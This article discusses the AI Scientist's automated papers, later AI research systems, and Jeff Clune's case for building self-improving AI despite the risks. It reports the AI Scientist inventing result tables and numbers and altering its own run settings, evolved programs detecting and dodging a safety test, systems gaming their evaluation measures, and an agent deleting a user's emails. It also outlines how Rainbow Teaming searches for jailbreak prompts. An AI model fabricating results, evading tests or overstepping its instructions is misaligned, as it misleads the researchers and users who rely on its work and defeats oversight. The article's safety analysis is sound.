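| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepts papers the conference rejected | Rejects papers the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, 2024 version | 65% | 31% | 39% |
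| Automated, *Nature* version | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The last row covers papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. On older papers it scored 69%.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people, though they note that the two conferences had different submissions. But it makes the opposite mistake, accepting about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the human committees rejected many papers that their counterparts liked. That leniency is a drawback in judging whether mediocre papers are good enough.

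This reviewer gave steadily higher scores to papers from newer models. The model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and papers from the most recent models came close to the borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper. The same reviewer graded every paper, so leniency can't explain these trends. Better writing might explain part of them, because the reviewer reads the finished paper and doesn't check the code.

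*Nature*'s editors called the workshop paper's finding perhaps "unusually underwhelming" and said that the interest lay in how the work was done. Their editorial appears in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026).

### Errors, novelty and the load on reviewers

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) is the most detailed outside test, and it covers version 1. The researchers asked the system to find ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. It classified all 12 as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training models on small groups of examples. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors.

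The other seven became papers, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, which made the new method look better than it could have been.

The seven papers cost $42 in total in model usage and took about 25 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline. They still considered the system a major advance and expected later versions to fix many of its faults.

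Their test covered only one topic and one dataset, and it used GPT-4o, which had completed far fewer papers than Claude in the developers' own trials. Version 2 deals with some coding failures by trying many variations and repairing those that crash. It is less clear whether version 2 has fixed the novelty check. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), which compares novelty checks across several systems, finds that version 1 goes ahead only with ideas its check has approved. In version 2, the model considers novelty while revising its proposal, and a person then picks which idea to run.

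Invented results have been hard to eliminate. When the developers told an early version always to include certain extra experiments, it sometimes made up a whole table of results for experiments it had not run. The developers then told it to report only what it had observed, but Beel and colleagues still found invented numbers in the papers they generated with it. The *Nature* paper lists false citations among the remaining faults and acknowledges that the system could keep making confident errors even as models improve.

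Cheap papers also create work for the people who check them. Lu and colleagues warned in 2024 that automated submissions could overwhelm peer review. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to make matters "much worse". The main 2026 conference banned purely AI-written submissions and required authors to say how they had used AI, but Sui told Scientific American that organisers usually can't detect AI use reliably.

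Clune agrees that there will be "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term, but he expects AI to eventually be far better at science than people. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, would prefer systems in which people examine and contribute to the work. Sakana AI watermarks its AI-written papers and recommends that others do the same, but dishonest authors can run the public code and remove the label.

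An early version of the AI Scientist also altered its own run settings. Lu and colleagues recommend running such systems inside an isolated software container, with limited storage and no internet access except to the database of papers.

### Automated research in late 2026

In July 2026, Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reported that no AI-generated paper had yet met the standard of a main conference or a top journal. The company Intology says a paper by its system Zochi passed review for the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference, though people checked the results and dealt with the reviewers.

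Automated research has moved much faster in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported progress on about one in eleven. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) says each result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal, computer-checkable proof might contain mistakes. It withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

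These results are far more substantial than a short paper about a method that didn't work, and they are easier to check. A mathematical proof contains the whole argument, and a computer can verify it if someone writes it in a formal language. A machine-learning paper can read well and still rest on a faulty experiment, as the workshop paper did. But outsiders can run the AI Scientist, as Beel and colleagues did, whereas researchers objected that OpenAI's model was closed.

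OpenAI's model also worked on problems it was given. The AI Scientist chooses its own questions within a topic, which is closer to what Clune wants from open-ended algorithms. He said in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) that, with more research, whole communities of AI agents could build on their own discoveries without end. The three workshop papers were separate projects, and the 2024 trials did not include the feedback that would have let one paper's findings shape the next idea.

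## What has Clune said about AI risk, and why does he build self-improving AI anyway?

Clune described the dangers of AI-generating algorithms in the same 2019 paper that proposed them. He wrote that such research is by definition an attempt to start "a runaway process" that leads to intelligence superior to our own. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But he thought a system that had done little of interest might suddenly take off once someone added a missing piece, and that the scientist responsible might find out only afterwards. In his view, this possibility made the research "more dangerous" than building AI by hand.

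He also worried about the AI's values, because designers have less control over an AI that emerges from a search than over one they assemble piece by piece. If the search imitates natural selection, it may favour violence and deception because they help agents survive, and some developers might accept that if it got them to general AI faster. The result would probably be a huge black box, although he noted that hand-built networks might be just as hard to understand. He also asked whether it would be ethical to run a search in which virtual agents suffer, as animals have throughout evolution. He wrote that raising such ideas was "risky for my career".

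### Surprises from digital evolution

Researchers in Clune's field had already seen many searches go wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Many are cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designers wanted. One evolved program got a perfect score by deleting the files that held the correct answers.

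In another case, programs evolved to get past a safety test. Charles Ofria, later one of Clune's postdoctoral advisers, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while but then began to rise, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, programs evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

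In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why open-ended searches are especially hard to control. They distinguish between what the designers want, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents want. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is a fairly direct translation of the designers' goal. In an open-ended search, it is more of a guess about which pressures will produce good results, much like regulating an economy. The agents may then develop desires that differ from what the search rewards. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who desire sex and use birth control to avoid having children.

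Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap could be good as well as bad. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans do more than try to have as many offspring as possible. It may therefore be good for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Most safety research, by contrast, tries to keep an AI's incentives closely aligned with ours.

The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. The paper suggests experiments, such as testing whether a search can find useful solutions without trying harmful ones, but offers "few confident recommendations".

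### From research papers to policy

In May 2023, Clune signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Other signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Peter Norvig, who later joined Recursive. The statement includes no probability of extinction and no policy recommendations.

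Clune supported specific policies as one of 25 co-authors of a paper that *Science* published in May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Their main demands are:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
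- Developers of the most powerful systems should have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable.
- Regulators should require these developers to give outside auditors extensive access from the start of development.
- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear.
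- Until regulations are complete, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which specify what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous capability.

Clune has also advised governments and safety organisations. His CV includes a private conversation in 2023 with Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, about how to regulate AI. He chaired the Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Committee from 2024 to 2025 and has served since 2025 on a Canadian government advisory group on safe AI. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the *Science* paper, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop safer AI, and Clune was a scientific adviser there from 2025 to 2026.

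### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

After Clune co-founded Recursive, many people asked him how he could work on self-improving AI given the risks. In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he answers that he has thought about the question for more than a decade and lost sleep over it. He works on it first because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create great abundance without further harm to the planet, and give everyone an almost free personal education. He expects "massive disruption" along the way and says society will have to rethink how it shares resources.

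The essay gives no estimate of the risk, and the argument needs one. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence leads to catastrophe, *B* the value of success and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. In the simplest calculation, building it is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If extinction would be ten times as bad as success would be good, *p* must be below about 9%. If it would be a hundred times as bad, *p* must be below 1%. Clune signed a statement that ranks AI with nuclear war, so he presumably doesn't think the risk is negligible. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on numbers he does not provide.

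This calculation also compares building superintelligence with never building it. A more practical choice is between building it soon and building it later, when people may know better how to control it. During a delay, people would go on suffering and dying from diseases it might cure, like the children with leukaemia and parents with Alzheimer's in Clune's examples. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day. Even then, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, though a delay helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer.

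Clune judged in 2019 that the benefits outweighed the risks, but added that AI "could prove an exception to the rule" that technology does more good than harm.

### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

Clune's second reason is that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so the best he can do is help make it safe. In 2019 he struggled to think of a powerful technology that people had not invented soon after they became able to. Human reproductive cloning may be an exception, since nobody has credibly reported it in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep was born. But cloning offers much less profit and military advantage than AI.

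In 2019, Clune argued that the technology was inevitable, so he should publish his ideas to let society prepare for them. He now uses the same argument to justify building the technology, which is harder to defend. Even if self-improving AI is certain to arrive, it isn't certain when it will arrive or how carefully people will build it. Bengio and colleagues, including Clune, warn that companies may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge. A new, well-funded company could add to that competitive pressure.

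In Clune's defence, the large labs are already automating their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026). Recursive may therefore speed up the field very little. But a company too small to affect the field's pace may also be too small to make it safer, unless its rivals adopt its safety methods. Clune could also have worked on safety without founding a competitor, as he did when he advised LawZero.

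Other people think that governments or companies can still control the pace. *Taking control (2023)* argues for moving the most advanced AI work into a secure international facility to keep the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. In September 2026, several AI executives joined a call to slow the technology's growth. The *Science* paper recommends that governments prepare to halt development when necessary. If governments can halt it, self-improving AI is not strictly inevitable, although Clune could reasonably believe that they won't or that a halt wouldn't last.

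Much of the disagreement is about how involved people will remain. Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives in improving models, while others mean a process that runs without people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, fears the fully autonomous kind. AI works much faster than people, so he expects progress to accelerate as it takes over more of the research. He told the Associated Press that pursuing this is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

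John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said that attempts to have models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. This is somewhat reassuring about supervised self-improvement, but it doesn't address Aguirre's worry about what happens when the supervision ends. In his essay, Clune sets no limit on how much of the process Recursive will hand over to AI.

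### Can open-ended search make AI safer?

Clune's third reason is that open-ended algorithms can find weaknesses in AI systems and help fix them. One of his examples is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), whose method builds on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Clune developed with Jean-Baptiste Mouret. Clune is not an author of the paper, but Tim Rocktäschel, his co-founder at Recursive, is.

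Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that get a language model to give unsafe answers. It stores them in a grid, with ten kinds of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. A language model takes a prompt from one square and rewrites it to suit another. The new prompt replaces the one already in that square if it draws a more unsafe answer. An attack that works for one kind of risk can therefore become a stepping stone to an attack for another.

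After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers then trained one of these models to refuse such prompts, and the success rate of a separate set of 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

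In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) look more broadly for what a model can and can't do. One model acts as a scientist, writing new kinds of tasks and the code or instructions for scoring the answers. It discards tasks that are too similar to those in its archive. Another model, or a second copy of the same one, then attempts each remaining task several times.

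When OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed at some very simple tasks. When asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scoring mostly agreed with human scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. But it was somewhat too generous, and it was less reliable on tasks that people rated very difficult. This seriously limits its use for testing superintelligence, whose work people would find hardest to check. The search was also far from complete, since about a fifth of the tasks it was proposing at the end were still new.

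Both methods find faults that human testers could miss. But they tested fixed models, whereas a self-improving system may change after it passes a test or learn to exploit the test. Ofria's programs exploited their test, and some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed the measure used to evaluate them. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced AI might behave differently during tests, and that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out.

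The same tools can also make AI more capable. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could train on the tasks they invent, which might drive self-improvement. Whether the tools make AI safer overall therefore depends on how developers use them.

### Should safety come first?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers must deal with the risks of open-ended agents before anyone deploys them widely. Their paper, which a leading machine-learning conference published in July 2026, starts from the DeepMind definition of open-endedness. If a system always goes on to produce something harder to predict, a safety check on its present outputs may not cover later ones. Let $H(s)$ be the harm that an observer, knowing only what the system has produced so far, expects from its output at a future time $s$, and let $h$ be the most harm that is acceptable. A safety check fails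 in this way if, for some time $u$ after $s$,

$$H(s)\le h<H(u)$$

In words, the output at time $s$ looks safe, but a later output, at time $u$, does not. Sheth and colleagues also argue that developers can't maximise safety, speed and novelty together, so they should state openly which they are giving up. They suggest allowing more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery.

The definition does not show that such failures are likely, because an unpredictable output needn't be harmful. AlphaGo kept surprising experts, but it could only play Go. The paper's real-world examples come from ordinary long-running agents. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Sheth and colleagues present such cases as early signs of what open-ended systems might do.

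Sheth and colleagues agree with Clune that open-ended methods can help with safety, and they recommend research on overseers that evolve along with the systems they watch. They do not want to restrict open-ended research in general. They differ from him mainly over timing. They want companies to test their safeguards rigorously and have outsiders help assess the risks, whereas Clune says that Recursive will prioritise safety "as we proceed" and expand its efforts "as needed".

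That promise is much less specific than the policies he supported in *Science*. In the essay, he does not commit Recursive to spending a particular share of its budget on safety, allowing outside audits or stopping if its systems show a specified dangerous ability. The *Science* paper aimed its strictest rules at the few most powerful systems, which Recursive may not be building yet. But a small company can make if-then commitments too, and may find them easier to make before it has a product to protect.

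Clune also has a financial interest in building self-improving AI. As a co-founder, he presumably owns part of Recursive, which investors value in the billions of dollars. He made his arguments about benefits and inevitability in 2019, long before the company existed, so the money does not explain why he first made them. But it does give him a reason to keep building if the risks turn out to be greater than he expected.
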